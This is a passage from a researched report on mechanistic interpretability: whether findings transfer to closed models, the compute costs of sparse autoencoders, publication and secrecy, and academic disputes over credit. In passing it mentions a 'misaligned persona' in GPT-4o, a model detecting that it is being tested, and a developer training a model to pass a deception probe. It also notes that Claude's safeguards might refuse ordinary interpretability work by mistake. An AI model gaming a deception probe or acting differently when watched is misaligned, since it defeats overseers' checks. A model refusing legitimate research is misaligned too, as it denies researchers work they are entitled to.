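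Smaller models show part of the pattern. *J-Space* applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This example involved reading the concepts but not swapping them, so it does not show that Gemma used them. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, and its staff noticed that swaps in the smaller ones easily overshoot.

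### Reasons to expect transfer, and to doubt it

The leading open and closed models are Transformers that learned from large amounts of text by predicting the next token. Nanda argues that this alone should lead them to develop something like a workspace, and nothing in the argument is specific to Claude. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which of them will be needed. Many other names also lead to basketball, and many later circuits may use it. It is therefore efficient to store the concept in the same format every time, much as programmers agree on a standard interface between parts of a program.

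Researchers also have some direct evidence that different networks contain similar features. Olah and colleagues had already found curve detectors in several image classifiers when they wrote *Zoom In*. Gemma and Llama both have a feature for words that rhyme with "night", even if they use it differently. OpenAI researchers found a "misaligned persona" in GPT-4o, a pattern in the activations linked to harmful behaviour across many subjects. Arditi and Chen reproduced the finding in Qwen and Llama, and Neuronpedia later featured their work.

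The reasons for doubt are strongest where a finding depends on how a company trained its model. After the initial training on text, developers train a model further to behave as a helpful assistant, and they publish few details about how. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude before and after this stage. The basic workspace was present before it, but the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared there during the processing of the user's message only after the further training. An outsider could therefore expect to find a workspace in an open model, but should be less confident of finding the same reactions in it.

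Similarly, Nanda is convinced that the workspace exists but suspects that some of the more detailed claims about its properties will not hold for other models.

Scale matters most for abilities that small models lack. Researchers cannot find the circuit for planning a rhyme in a model that does not plan rhymes, or study how a model detects that it is being tested if it cannot do so. Consistent with this, researchers reproduced simpler results, such as concepts shared across languages, in small and medium-sized open models, but mostly did not reproduce rhyme planning. So far, though, they cannot separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its being closed, because nearly all the open models they used were also much smaller than the leading ones. These methods can be applied to larger open models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, includes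 one for a Qwen model with 122 billion weights, and Nanda's team tried a Qwen model with 397 billion. The lens seemed to work reasonably well on the larger model, though the team did not check it carefully.

On this evidence, a university group that finds a general mechanism in a good open model, such as a way of storing intermediate results, can reasonably expect something similar in closed models. It should be much less sure that the details match and assume very little about how a closed model's assistant character works inside. But the evidence is thin, because it consists mainly of two discoveries from one company, and most of the attempts to reproduce them involved people at frontier companies.

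### A test that would settle the matter

A direct test would check whether findings that outsiders made in open models also hold in a closed one. An independent panel could choose 30 such findings. For each, the original researchers would write down in advance what they expected and what would count as a failure. The company would then run their code on its model and publish all 30 results.

Researchers would also have to run the same 30 tests on a second open model from a different developer. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a finding had failed because the new model was closed or because it was a different model, as may have happened with the rhyme feature in Gemma and Llama. If 20 of the findings held in the second open model and 19 in the closed one, universities could rely on open models about as safely as they rely on any single model. If only 8 held in the closed one, much of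 their work would be little help in understanding the systems people use. If 17 held, the question would remain open, since a difference of three in 30 could easily be chance.

The second open model and the closed one should be about equally capable, such as the open Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which score 148.2 and 147.2 on Epoch's index. Researchers could then look for the reason some findings did not hold in the closed model. Scale would be the likely explanation if the effect grew steadily with model size within one open family. If the closed model showed the effect before its assistant training but not afterwards, the likely cause would be the company's own training.

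Google DeepMind is well placed to run a first version of the test because it makes both the closed Gemini models and the open Gemma models. Its researchers could apply the same tools to both, and Nanda has written that the J-lens seems worth trying on Gemini. Gemini and Gemma probably have more in common than models from different companies, so a finding that held in Gemma but failed in Gemini would give everyone who works only on open models serious reason to doubt that their results apply to closed ones. For the same reason, a finding that held in both would be less informative, and the test would still need repeating at Anthropic or OpenAI.

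## What the work costs in computing power and engineering

A university group that wants to repeat a company's experiment on an open-weight model needs processors, storage and people who can program them, even though anyone can download the model. How much it needs depends mostly on the method. A probe may take a few seconds of computing, while a very large sparse autoencoder (SAE) can take a sizeable fraction of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

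### Two autoencoders, small and large

The cost of training an SAE follows from its shape. If a layer's activations are a list of d numbers and the dictionary has m features, the encoder and the decoder each have d × m weights. For each token the computer does one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes 4dm operations. It then works backwards through the SAE to find how each weight should change, and this takes about twice as many. In total,

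operations per training token ≈ 12dm

Researchers often compute the activations first and save them. At two bytes a number,

storage per token, for one layer = 2d bytes

Suppose a researcher studies a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers produce 4,096 numbers per token, and trains an SAE with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens. Training the SAE takes about 6.4 billion operations per token, or 5 × 10¹⁹ in total. An Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) made for AI work, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one would finish in about 36 hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the training would cost a little over $100.

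OpenAI's study of GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), is a useful basis for the large case. It describes an SAE with 16 million features trained on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, so the table's width of 16,384 is an assumption.

| | Small case | Large case |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the activations (d) | 4,096 | 16,384 |
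| Features (m) | 131,072 | 16.8 million |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 40 billion |
| Operations | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Time on H100s | 36 GPU-hours | 92,000 GPU-hours |
| Time with the largest possible saving from sparse computation | 6 GPU-hours | 15,000 GPU-hours |
| Storage for one layer | 66 terabytes | 1.3 petabytes |

The large SAE needs about 2,500 times as much computation as the small one, because the amount needed is proportional to the width times the number of features times the number of tokens, and all three are larger.

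Sparse computation lowers these figures. Only a few features are active for any token, so most multiplications in the decoder and backward pass are by zero, and Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips them. The encoder's forward pass still needs all its operations, because the computer has to score every feature before picking the active ones. That pass takes 2dm of the original 12dm operations, so sparse computation can reduce the total by a factor of nearly six.

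The large SAE also needs a lot of memory. Its roughly 550 billion weights, at two bytes each, would fill 14 H100s before training began. Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE into 512 parts. On 512 H100s, the large case would take about a week without the sparse software, or 30 hours with the full saving, if the processors lost no time exchanging data. In practice, they lose a good deal of time this way. An SAE has so few layers that some standard ways of dividing a network among processors do not work, and Gao and colleagues found that a simple version of their program could be ten times slower than the one they used.

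### Running the model under study

An SAE is trained on another model's activations, so researchers have to run that model first. This takes about two operations per weight for each token. For 8 billion weights and 8 billion tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 89 hours on one H100, which is longer than it takes to train the small SAE. Researchers who need only the middle layer can stop halfway through the model and save about half the time. They can also collect the activations for SAEs on every layer in a single full run.

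According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the start-up's engineers collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. The activations covered 3 billion tokens and took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,400, which many university groups could afford.

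They might find the programming harder. At 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example rate for a simple approach, the job would have taken nearly a year. Goodfire's machines each reached 14,000 tokens a second with a modified version of SGLang, a free program for running large models quickly. SGLang gains speed by joining text from unrelated requests into one long list and cutting long documents into pieces, so the activations come out jumbled. Goodfire's engineers wrote code to trace each one back to its document and position. To save the data without pausing the model, their program first copies each batch to a spare area of the GPU's memory, and a separate process then moves it to disk.

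### What published projects used

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, is the best check on these calculations because its developers published unusually full figures. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of Google's TPU v3 chips took 45 milliseconds to train an SAE with 131,072 features on a batch of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, which is close to the estimate for the small case, allowing for eight older chips instead of one newer one. The developers stored each number in four bytes instead of two, so the data for one layer of the 9-billion-weight model filled about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes).

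A university could afford a single SAE of this kind, but the whole project was much more expensive because Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 2,000, covering three places in every layer of two models at several degrees of sparseness. They used roughly 6 × 10²² operations, over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of storage. The computing would take some 44,000 GPU-hours on H100s and cost about $130,000 at the assumed price. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the project, it said the SAEs had taken about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model.

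Storing that much data saved money. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as computing them again. They used Google's equipment, and they acknowledge that a group with little disk space or slow disks might do better to generate activations during training.

For the next version, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, five times as much as before, and trained more than a trillion weights for Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. Components that span several layers added to the difficulty, because each added layer makes the training batches larger and increases the demand for computing and memory (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The release includes cross-layer transcoders, which circuit tracing uses, only for the two smallest models.

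Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Claude. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, describes three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, but it doesn't give the model's size and leaves the units off some charts. The team chose to study the stream of numbers that passes between layers partly because it is narrower than the MLP's and so takes less computing to work with. They also ran many smaller trials to find the best way to divide a given amount of computing between more features and longer training, and these trials added to the computing used for the final run.

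About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. That leaves about 12 million working features out of 34 million, so the widely repeated figure of over 30 million features in Sonnet seems to include the silent ones. Some silent features may represent very rare concepts, but each took as much computation to train as a working feature. Gao and colleagues reduced the silent share to 7% in their 16-million-feature SAE by choosing better starting weights and adding a loss term that trains silent features. They published both techniques and their code, so outsiders with less money can avoid the same waste.

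Even at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues lacked the computing to train their largest SAE until it stopped improving. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing. A better reconstruction would probably need many more features, and the computing required grows faster than the number of features. In their experiments on GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as m to the power 0.65, where m is the number of features. The computing per token grows in proportion to m, so the total grows roughly as m to the power 1.65, and an SAE with ten times as many features needs about 45 times as much computing.

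If this trend continued, an SAE with a billion features, one for each concept that Amodei thinks even a small model may contain, would need about 850 times as much computing power as one with 16.8 million. Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break at some point because each feature would have fewer examples to learn from, and the computing power needed would presumably then rise even faster. As a remedy, they suggest dividing the SAE into sections and running only some of them for each token. If such designs work well, the estimate for a billion features is much too high.

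Researchers then have to find out what the features mean. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, at the time Anthropic's strongest model, to rate how well descriptions of features fitted the text that activated them. If a model read 2,000 tokens of examples for each feature, it would read 24 billion tokens to describe 12 million features. Gao and colleagues found one test of such descriptions extremely expensive to run with GPT-4, and used a cheaper method that recognises only simple patterns of words.

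### Engineers as a bottleneck

Anthropic's early papers on toy models needed little engineering, but by 2024 its interpretability research needed more. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) predicts that engineering will be one of the main bottlenecks in the field, and gives shuffling data as an example.

An SAE can learn false patterns from activations in their original order, so the team has to shuffle them before training. At first all the data fitted on one GPU. When it no longer did, the team split the shuffle into jobs that each read the entire dataset and wrote out their own share in random order. Shuffling this way took hours, and later days. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had 100 billion samples of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

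In the system that replaced it, each job reads part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together hold a hundredth of the data, and the team can shuffle that portion separately. If it is still too large for one machine's memory, splitting it the same way makes the portions another hundred times smaller. With 100 gigabytes of memory per machine, the 66 terabytes of the small case would take three rounds of shuffling, and the 1.3 petabytes of the large case would take four.

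Anthropic acknowledges that this problem is not novel, but solving it was one of many routine jobs that somebody had to do before the research could continue. Another was to search 100 million tokens so that researchers could read the passages that most strongly activate each of several million features. The interpretability team had 18 members in June 2024 and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers.

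OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Goodfire all described similar difficulties. Two of these descriptions appeared in research papers, which, unlike a recruitment post, were not written to attract applicants. Doctoral students can rent GPUs by the hour more easily than they can find colleagues who know how to use hundreds of them efficiently.

### What one GPU can do

Many interpretability methods need none of this machinery. To train a probe that distinguishes praise from complaint in film reviews, a researcher might run a model with 8 billion weights on a thousand reviews of 200 tokens each. This takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 can do in about 8 seconds. Storing one set of activations for each review takes 8 megabytes in total. The probe has only 4,097 parameters, and a laptop can train it.

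Activation patching also takes little computing power. To test every position in a ten-token prompt at each of 32 layers, a researcher runs the model 320 times, which in theory takes an H100 less than a second. Steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model writes, takes even less. It requires 4,096 additions per token, compared with the 16 billion operations the model itself performs.

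These methods mainly require enough memory to hold the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits easily on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights needs two H100s. Goodfire had to spread Kimi K2 Thinking over eight GPUs, so even a simple probe on that model would need an eight-GPU machine.

Lieberum and colleagues also say that SAEs, unlike steering and probes, can be so expensive and difficult to train that they limit what interpretability researchers attempt. This burden could shrink if the field relies less on SAEs. Nanda's team has turned to probes, for instance, and fitting the J-lens to Qwen took only 25 short texts. Circuit tracing increases the burden because it needs transcoders for many layers, though a university can use ready-made ones if they exist for the model it wants to study.

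### The gap between companies and universities

The cost of training the models themselves has already driven universities out of much of AI research. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing power for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up only of industry researchers built about 81%.

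Companies also had better equipment for everyday research. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with industry authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic ones. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to academics' lack of money and engineers, since doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams, while a large cluster needs dedicated staff. They also point out that academics work on a wider range of questions, many of which don't need much computing.

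These figures end in 2022, before most of the work on SAEs in language models. They also measure who trains models, whereas most interpretability researchers study models that someone else has trained. Universities can study open-weight models that they could never have paid to train. The same study shows academics adapting in this way after Google released BERT, with the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and its relatives more than tripling between 2019 and 2021.

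A fivefold gap in hardware matters little for a probe. It would stretch the small SAE's 36 hours to about a week, which is inconvenient but bearable for a group that needs only one. The gap becomes serious when researchers want SAEs for every layer, or dictionaries with many millions of features. A university group will then probably depend on someone else to train them, which limits it to the models and layers they chose.

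### AI systems as research assistants

Much of the engineering that slowed these teams is writing and fixing code, which AI systems can increasingly do. According to *A Fable about the future of power*, a June 2026 issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, Anthropic's researchers use Claude Fable 5 and the stronger Claude Mythos to automate much of their work on new models. About a month after joining the company, Liv Gorton reported having personally written almost no code. Another employee, Nat McAleese, had barely written a line since Fable arrived.

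These are employees' comments about their own company's product, and writing less code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who likes Anthropic's models, complained that the company was relying on Claude too much and did not realise how many bugs this was introducing. Such mistakes could be hard to spot in interpretability, where a program that matches activations to the wrong tokens, for example, can still produce a plausible chart.

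Outsiders did not get the same help, because Mythos was not publicly available at the time and Anthropic had built safeguards into Fable to stop customers from using it for frontier AI development. The company at first hid these limits to make them harder to get around. It disclosed them after widespread protests but left them in place. Anthropic said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode America's advantage. Transformer notes that the limits also keep a valuable tool from competitors, and argues that the public should ask who gets to make such decisions rather than guess the company's motives.

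It is unclear whether the limits affected interpretability research. A request to train a probe on a small open model looks quite unlike frontier development. But a program that spreads a trillion-parameter model over many GPUs, records its activations and trains another large network on them resembles the software companies use to build new models. A safeguard could block a request for such a program by mistake, and researchers working on large models would be the most likely to be affected. Someone could test this by giving Fable ordinary interpretability tasks of increasing scale and recording which ones it refused or did badly.

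Small groups have the most to gain from a good AI assistant, because they have the fewest engineers. If the strongest assistants stay inside the companies, the teams that already have engineers will benefit first. Outsiders can instead use open-weight models, which are only months behind. Once researchers have downloaded a copy, the developer cannot add new restrictions to it.

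## What companies publish and what they hold back

To repeat a company's experiment, outsiders need a description of what it did, its code, its trained autoencoders or the means to make their own, and ideally the model it studied. The leading companies make their interpretability papers free to read but share much less of the rest. Anthropic also usually publishes its papers without prior peer review.

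### From a journal to a company website

According to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research founded *Distill* in March 2017 as a peer-reviewed machine learning journal. Its articles could include interactive diagrams. Its three editors-in-chief were Chris Olah, Shan Carter of Google Brain and Arvind Satyanarayan of MIT. Just over a year after the launch, the editors claimed more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper (Distill, 2018). That average would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, though the editors admitted that a small journal can more easily limit itself to papers that get cited.

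The journal was always fairly close to the companies. Critics pointed out that most of its authors worked at Google and that its editors often published in it. When an editor submitted an article, another editor decided whether to accept it, and the editors kept several of their own articles out to avoid the appearance of favouritism.

Distill's editors suspended publication in July 2021. They were volunteers, and Distill (2021) described many of them as burnt out. They had spent more than 50 hours improving some early articles, and it was awkward to coach an author for weeks and then accept or reject the result. They had also stopped believing a journal was necessary, because open-minded institutions took good online articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones ignored them even in a journal.

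Anthropic's interpretability team opened the *Transformer Circuits Thread* five months after *Distill* went on hiatus, and gave the hiatus as its reason for not submitting there. This is accurate, but it makes the choice sound more forced than it was. Olah had helped draft the hiatus announcement, which argued that most papers are better off self-published.

*Distill*'s editors argued that researchers should publish their own work. Authors who do so can publish quickly and in any format. They usually ask colleagues for comments first, and the editors found these more useful than formal reviews, because the colleagues want to help and the authors want to move fast. The editors also doubted that referees catch many errors, and thought reviewers' effort would be better spent on the few papers that are important or controversial. When *Distill* published discussions of such papers, reviewers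 put in far more work than they did for routine reviews.

The editors also listed the benefits of journal review. It can keep out results that nobody can reproduce, save readers' time, help junior researchers, treat unknown authors fairly, and push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. The editors gave reasons why other arrangements could do better on errors, feedback and fairness, but gave none for engagement between institutions. Much of the later quarrel between company and university researchers was about that engagement.

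They did see that an article on one organisation's website can look as if it belongs to that organisation, which may put off collaborators from elsewhere. They suggested giving each article its own website, as the researcher David Ha had done. Anthropic cited Ha as its model but put all its articles on one site run by its own team. It gave the site a neutral name and invited other institutions to take part.

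Besides finished papers, the team had used the site by March 2024 to publish informal notes, exercises, rough videos and several collections of small results called "Circuits Updates". In a note on the coordinates that Transformers use internally, the team described its conclusion as provisional. Few journals would print such material, and other researchers can use it months before a full paper would be ready.

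### Who checks the other channels

Much early mechanistic work appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Readers can criticise a post in the comments, sometimes in great detail, but nobody has to approve its science before it goes up. The same is true of preprints, papers that authors put online before or instead of formal review.

Company researchers also submit papers to journals and the main conferences, which send them to outside referees. They often post a preprint first. Sharkey and colleagues, who include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, posted their review of the field's open problems in January 2025. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published its version in September.

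Review at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is quicker and lighter. For the 2026 meeting, the organisers allowed five weeks between the deadline and the decisions. They took submissions of work at any stage, including papers the main conference had already accepted, because a workshop paper does not count as a formal publication. For the previous meeting, the organisers told authors that referees would consider whether others could reproduce their results, and encouraged them to share code.

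Outside review also depends on how good the referees are. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) used the same AI-text detector on the workshop's reviews as on its submissions. The detector classified almost all the 2024 reviews as human-written. In 2026 it flagged some of the text in half the reviews and all of it in 17%.

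The detector measures only style, so these figures do not show how many referees let a machine judge the paper. But Arditi and colleagues found 24 largely machine-written papers with both human-written and machine-written reviews, and the machine-written reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. As a remedy, they suggest publishing the authors' names on every submission after review, including rejected ones, as one major conference already does.

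System cards are reports that companies publish with new models to describe their tests, and Anthropic has included interpretability results in some of them. No outside referees review these reports. A company's own staff write them and decide what goes in, usually to meet a launch deadline.

### What came with seven papers

The table covers seven well-known works by company researchers, all free to read. "Trained tools" means the SAEs, transcoders or lenses that the researchers fitted to a model.

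| Work | Company and year | Code | Trained tools | Model studied | What an outsider can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, on car and curve detectors | OpenAI, 2020 | Released | None needed | InceptionV1, public | Nearly everything |
| Bricken and colleagues, on SAE features | Anthropic, 2023 | Not released | Features to browse online | One-layer model, not released | The method, on a similar small model |
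| Templeton and colleagues, on larger SAEs | Anthropic, 2024 | Not released | Features to browse online | Claude 3 Sonnet, closed | The method, on an open model |
| Gao and colleagues, on scaling SAEs | OpenAI, 2024 | Released | Released for GPT-2 only | GPT-2, open; GPT-4, closed | The GPT-2 experiments |
| Lieberum and colleagues, on Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Released for using the SAEs | Released | Gemma 2, open-weight | Tests of the SAEs; training them again is expensive |
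| Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic, 2025 | Released later, for open models | Released later, for open models | Closed | The method, on an open model |
| Gurnee and colleagues, on the global workspace | Anthropic, 2026 | Released, for open models | Available for open models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, closed | The method, on an open model |

Whether a company released its tools depended more on the model being studied than on the company. In a single project, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 but withheld those for GPT-4. Anthropic has become more open with its methods since 2024, but outsiders cannot run the original experiment on the original model for any of its four works.

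An SAE for a closed model would be of little use to outsiders. They could compare the directions of its features, but without the model's activations they could not tell which features are active on a given text. Publishing the SAE would also reveal a trade secret, the width of the model's activations, because each feature's direction has that many entries.

A paper can still give outsiders enough detail to apply a method elsewhere, which is how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) spread. But some of Templeton and colleagues' charts lack units, so a group that trains its own SAEs cannot check whether it is getting similar results for a similar amount of computing.

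### Reasons for keeping things back

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason for holding research back. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google's competitors had built their language models on the Transformer. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain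 AI edge* (2025) describes the change as a move away from the laboratory's long tradition of open research.

The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, objected that such rules would stifle innovation. Start-ups benefit from free research from Google, but the history of the Transformer supports the objection.

These reports concerned AI research in general, and Google DeepMind kept publishing interpretability work despite the rules. Later that year it released Gemma Scope 2, and Nanda's team publicly explained its change of direction. A paper on explaining a model's behaviour reveals less to competitors than one on building a better model. Outsiders cannot tell, however, whether the company delayed or dropped other interpretability papers.

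Anthropic's commercial reason for withholding research could become stronger, since Amodei wants to turn interpretability into a competitive advantage. Publishing a valuable method for explaining mortgage decisions, for example, would give that advantage away. The disclosure law that Amodei favours would not prevent this secrecy, because a company could comply by describing its tests while keeping its best methods to itself.

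Security is another reason to withhold work, and the case is strongest for the models themselves. Amodei notes that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. The case for withholding some tools is weaker and follows from his comparison with a test set. If Anthropic published a probe for deception, another developer could train a model to pass it and then advertise the result. But outsiders cannot judge a probe they have never seen, so if a company keeps one secret, they have to take its word.

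Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some members of the alignment community, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, argued against publishing interpretability research because they feared it would speed up AI development. A finding about how networks work might suggest a better design, inspire someone else to look for one, or help engineers diagnose a failing model faster. A milder proposal was to publish most work but show the riskiest findings only to a few trusted people at first. Under this proposal, basic discoveries about how networks store information would count as risky, but not one more circuit or probe.

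Much of this debate began with H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language-model design that replaces most of a Transformer's attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. Its designers drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads. They used the task these heads perform to find out what the replacement mechanism did badly, then changed the design to do it better.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, discusses what to conclude from H3. A commenter who had helped start the wider debate about publication wrote there that no advance credited to interpretability was known to have lasted as models grew, or to have contributed to the strongest ones. But the commenter did not conclude that researchers should publish everything, because so few advances of any kind last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

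Defenders of publication reply that making AI safe will probably take many people, who cannot build on work they have never seen. Researchers also check their results more carefully when they expect strangers to read them. Some defenders add that a researcher whose results would be too dangerous to share should probably have chosen a different project. Induction heads are a fair test of these arguments. They led to H3, but they also gave university and company researchers a shared example to work on, and so far the second effect looks much larger.

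A finding that would help everyone build stronger models would also help a company's rivals. When a company does not publish such a finding, outsiders cannot tell whether it was trying to avoid speeding up AI or to protect its commercial advantage.

### The quarrel over credit

When mechanistic researchers began submitting papers to academic conferences, university researchers' complaints were often sharp. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, made one of the most specific in 2023. He welcomed a new paper on reading and controlling what language models represent as important work, but regretted that it ignored a large body of research from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

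The paper Belinkov criticised was by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, not from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. His complaint was about a research community that included many people outside the companies, though that community took company work as its starting point. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides for newcomers often begin their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, about when Anthropic's papers began to appear. A student who relied on such a guide would miss the arguments about probes that university researchers had been having since 2018.

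Language researchers had used sparse methods related to sparse autoencoders since at least 2018, five years before Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a Transformer. Amodei calls sparse autoencoders an existing technique from signal processing, says others found this use for them in parallel with Anthropic, and traces superposition to a 2016 paper. The new contribution was to show how much researchers could find inside a language model with the method, which prompted many others to adopt it.

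Academics care about credit for being first because their careers depend on recognition, but the quarrel was also scientific. University researchers had learned that a probe can detect information in a network without showing that the network uses it, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders inherit many of the same problems. Researchers who did not know the earlier work had to relearn this lesson, which a university referee would probably have pointed out.

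For a while, though, the two groups had little chance to review each other's work. Some mechanistic researchers may have assumed that university researchers stayed off the forums because they weren't interested. Belinkov publicly invited the newcomers to submit to BlackboxNLP, arguing that shared conferences would help even people who disagreed about methods. Nanda conceded on a BlackboxNLP panel that the newcomers generally preferred machine-learning conferences or their own workshops. One deterrent had been the ACL's restrictions on preprints, because people used to posting results immediately had to wait around the time of submission. The ACL dropped the restrictions in 2024, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma Scope appeared at BlackboxNLP the same year.

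### The rejected workshop

Amodei, by contrast, complained about an academic conference, ICML. If it had really rejected a popular workshop "on seemingly pretextual grounds", he thought the decision was short-sighted, since academics in AI were looking for ways to stay relevant. He did not name the workshop, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met at ICML in 2024 and not in 2025.

Neither the organisers nor ICML seems to have explained the decision publicly, so the reasons for it are unknown. They may have been ordinary ones, such as strong competition or overlap with other proposals. In its 2025 call for proposals, ICML warned that many well-reviewed proposals would be rejected, often because several highly rated ones had nearly the same theme. It received about 150 proposals that year. ICML 2025 also hosted a workshop on "Actionable Interpretability", which an attendee describes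 in the LessWrong post *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science?*, and the chairs may have felt that one workshop in the field was enough.

ICML also told applicants that it preferred new workshops to long-running ones. This would not have been a strong reason to refuse the mechanistic interpretability workshop, which would have been in its second edition, because ICML favoured first and perhaps second editions.

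The workshop met at NeurIPS in December 2025 instead, and ICML accepted it for 2026, when competition was much stiffer. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) explain that they chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals. They first cut the list to about 70, all of which they thought would have made great workshops. They made the final choice without outside reviewers and admit that it partly reflected their personal taste. Courtney Paquette was also one of the three workshop chairs in 2025.

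There were many good proposals, and choosing among them left much room for taste. A rejected organiser could easily find the stated reasons weak, and they might look like a pretext even if nobody was hostile to the subject. The acceptance in 2026 does not show that the earlier decision was fair, but it makes lasting resistance at ICML seem unlikely.

Interpretability researchers meet resistance at universities as well as at companies. Potts, who is at Stanford, wrote that everyone in the field is used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. At the "Actionable Interpretability" workshop, someone asked the panel how to interest researchers who do not find interpretability very useful. Doubts about usefulness differ from prejudice against company research, and better results could answer those doubts.

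### What self-publication gained and cost

Publishing its own research gave Anthropic less of a speed advantage than it might seem, because a preprint is just as fast. Hoagy Cunningham and his co-authors posted their paper on sparse autoencoders online in 2023, so people could read it without waiting for peer review. They also submitted it to the International Conference on Learning Representations, which published it in 2024 after referees had reviewed it.

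The gain in presentation is more convincing. Preprint servers mostly offer static documents, while Bricken and colleagues let readers browse thousands of features online and see the text that activates each one. Sceptical readers could therefore examine features beyond the examples highlighted in the paper. The format also suits results too small or tentative for a conference paper.

Anthropic arranged outside review of its global workspace paper by inviting signed commentaries, which are public. For theirs, Nanda and two MATS scholars repeated the experiments on Qwen, which is far more work than referees usually do. This fits the *Distill* editors' view that people review more carefully when the paper matters and others will read their reviews. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and it can decide not to invite commentaries on a paper that it expects to be received badly.

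An independent referee reviewing the evidence on rhyme planning could have asked whether other changes to Haiku's activations had the same concentrated effect as a rhyme feature. *Planning or Improvisation?* later made this comparison in smaller open models. A referee could have requested it without access to Haiku, but only Anthropic could have run it on that model. The closed model has therefore been a bigger obstacle to checking this finding than the lack of formal review.

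Formal review would not solve everything, because the field has no agreed way to check an experiment. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al.) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third group found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too inconsistent for the results to be compared. A referee who sees only one of two such papers has little chance of noticing the conflict. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines by reviewing each other's work continuously, including after publication.

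## Who decides what the field works on

Companies can influence interpretability researchers they do not employ. When a famous laboratory publishes a striking result, other researchers have a method to copy and some assurance that people will read their work. The clearest example is sparse autoencoders, which became the main project of mechanistic interpretability after Anthropic's 2023 paper. A Google DeepMind team later helped turn opinion against them.

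### The rise of sparse autoencoders

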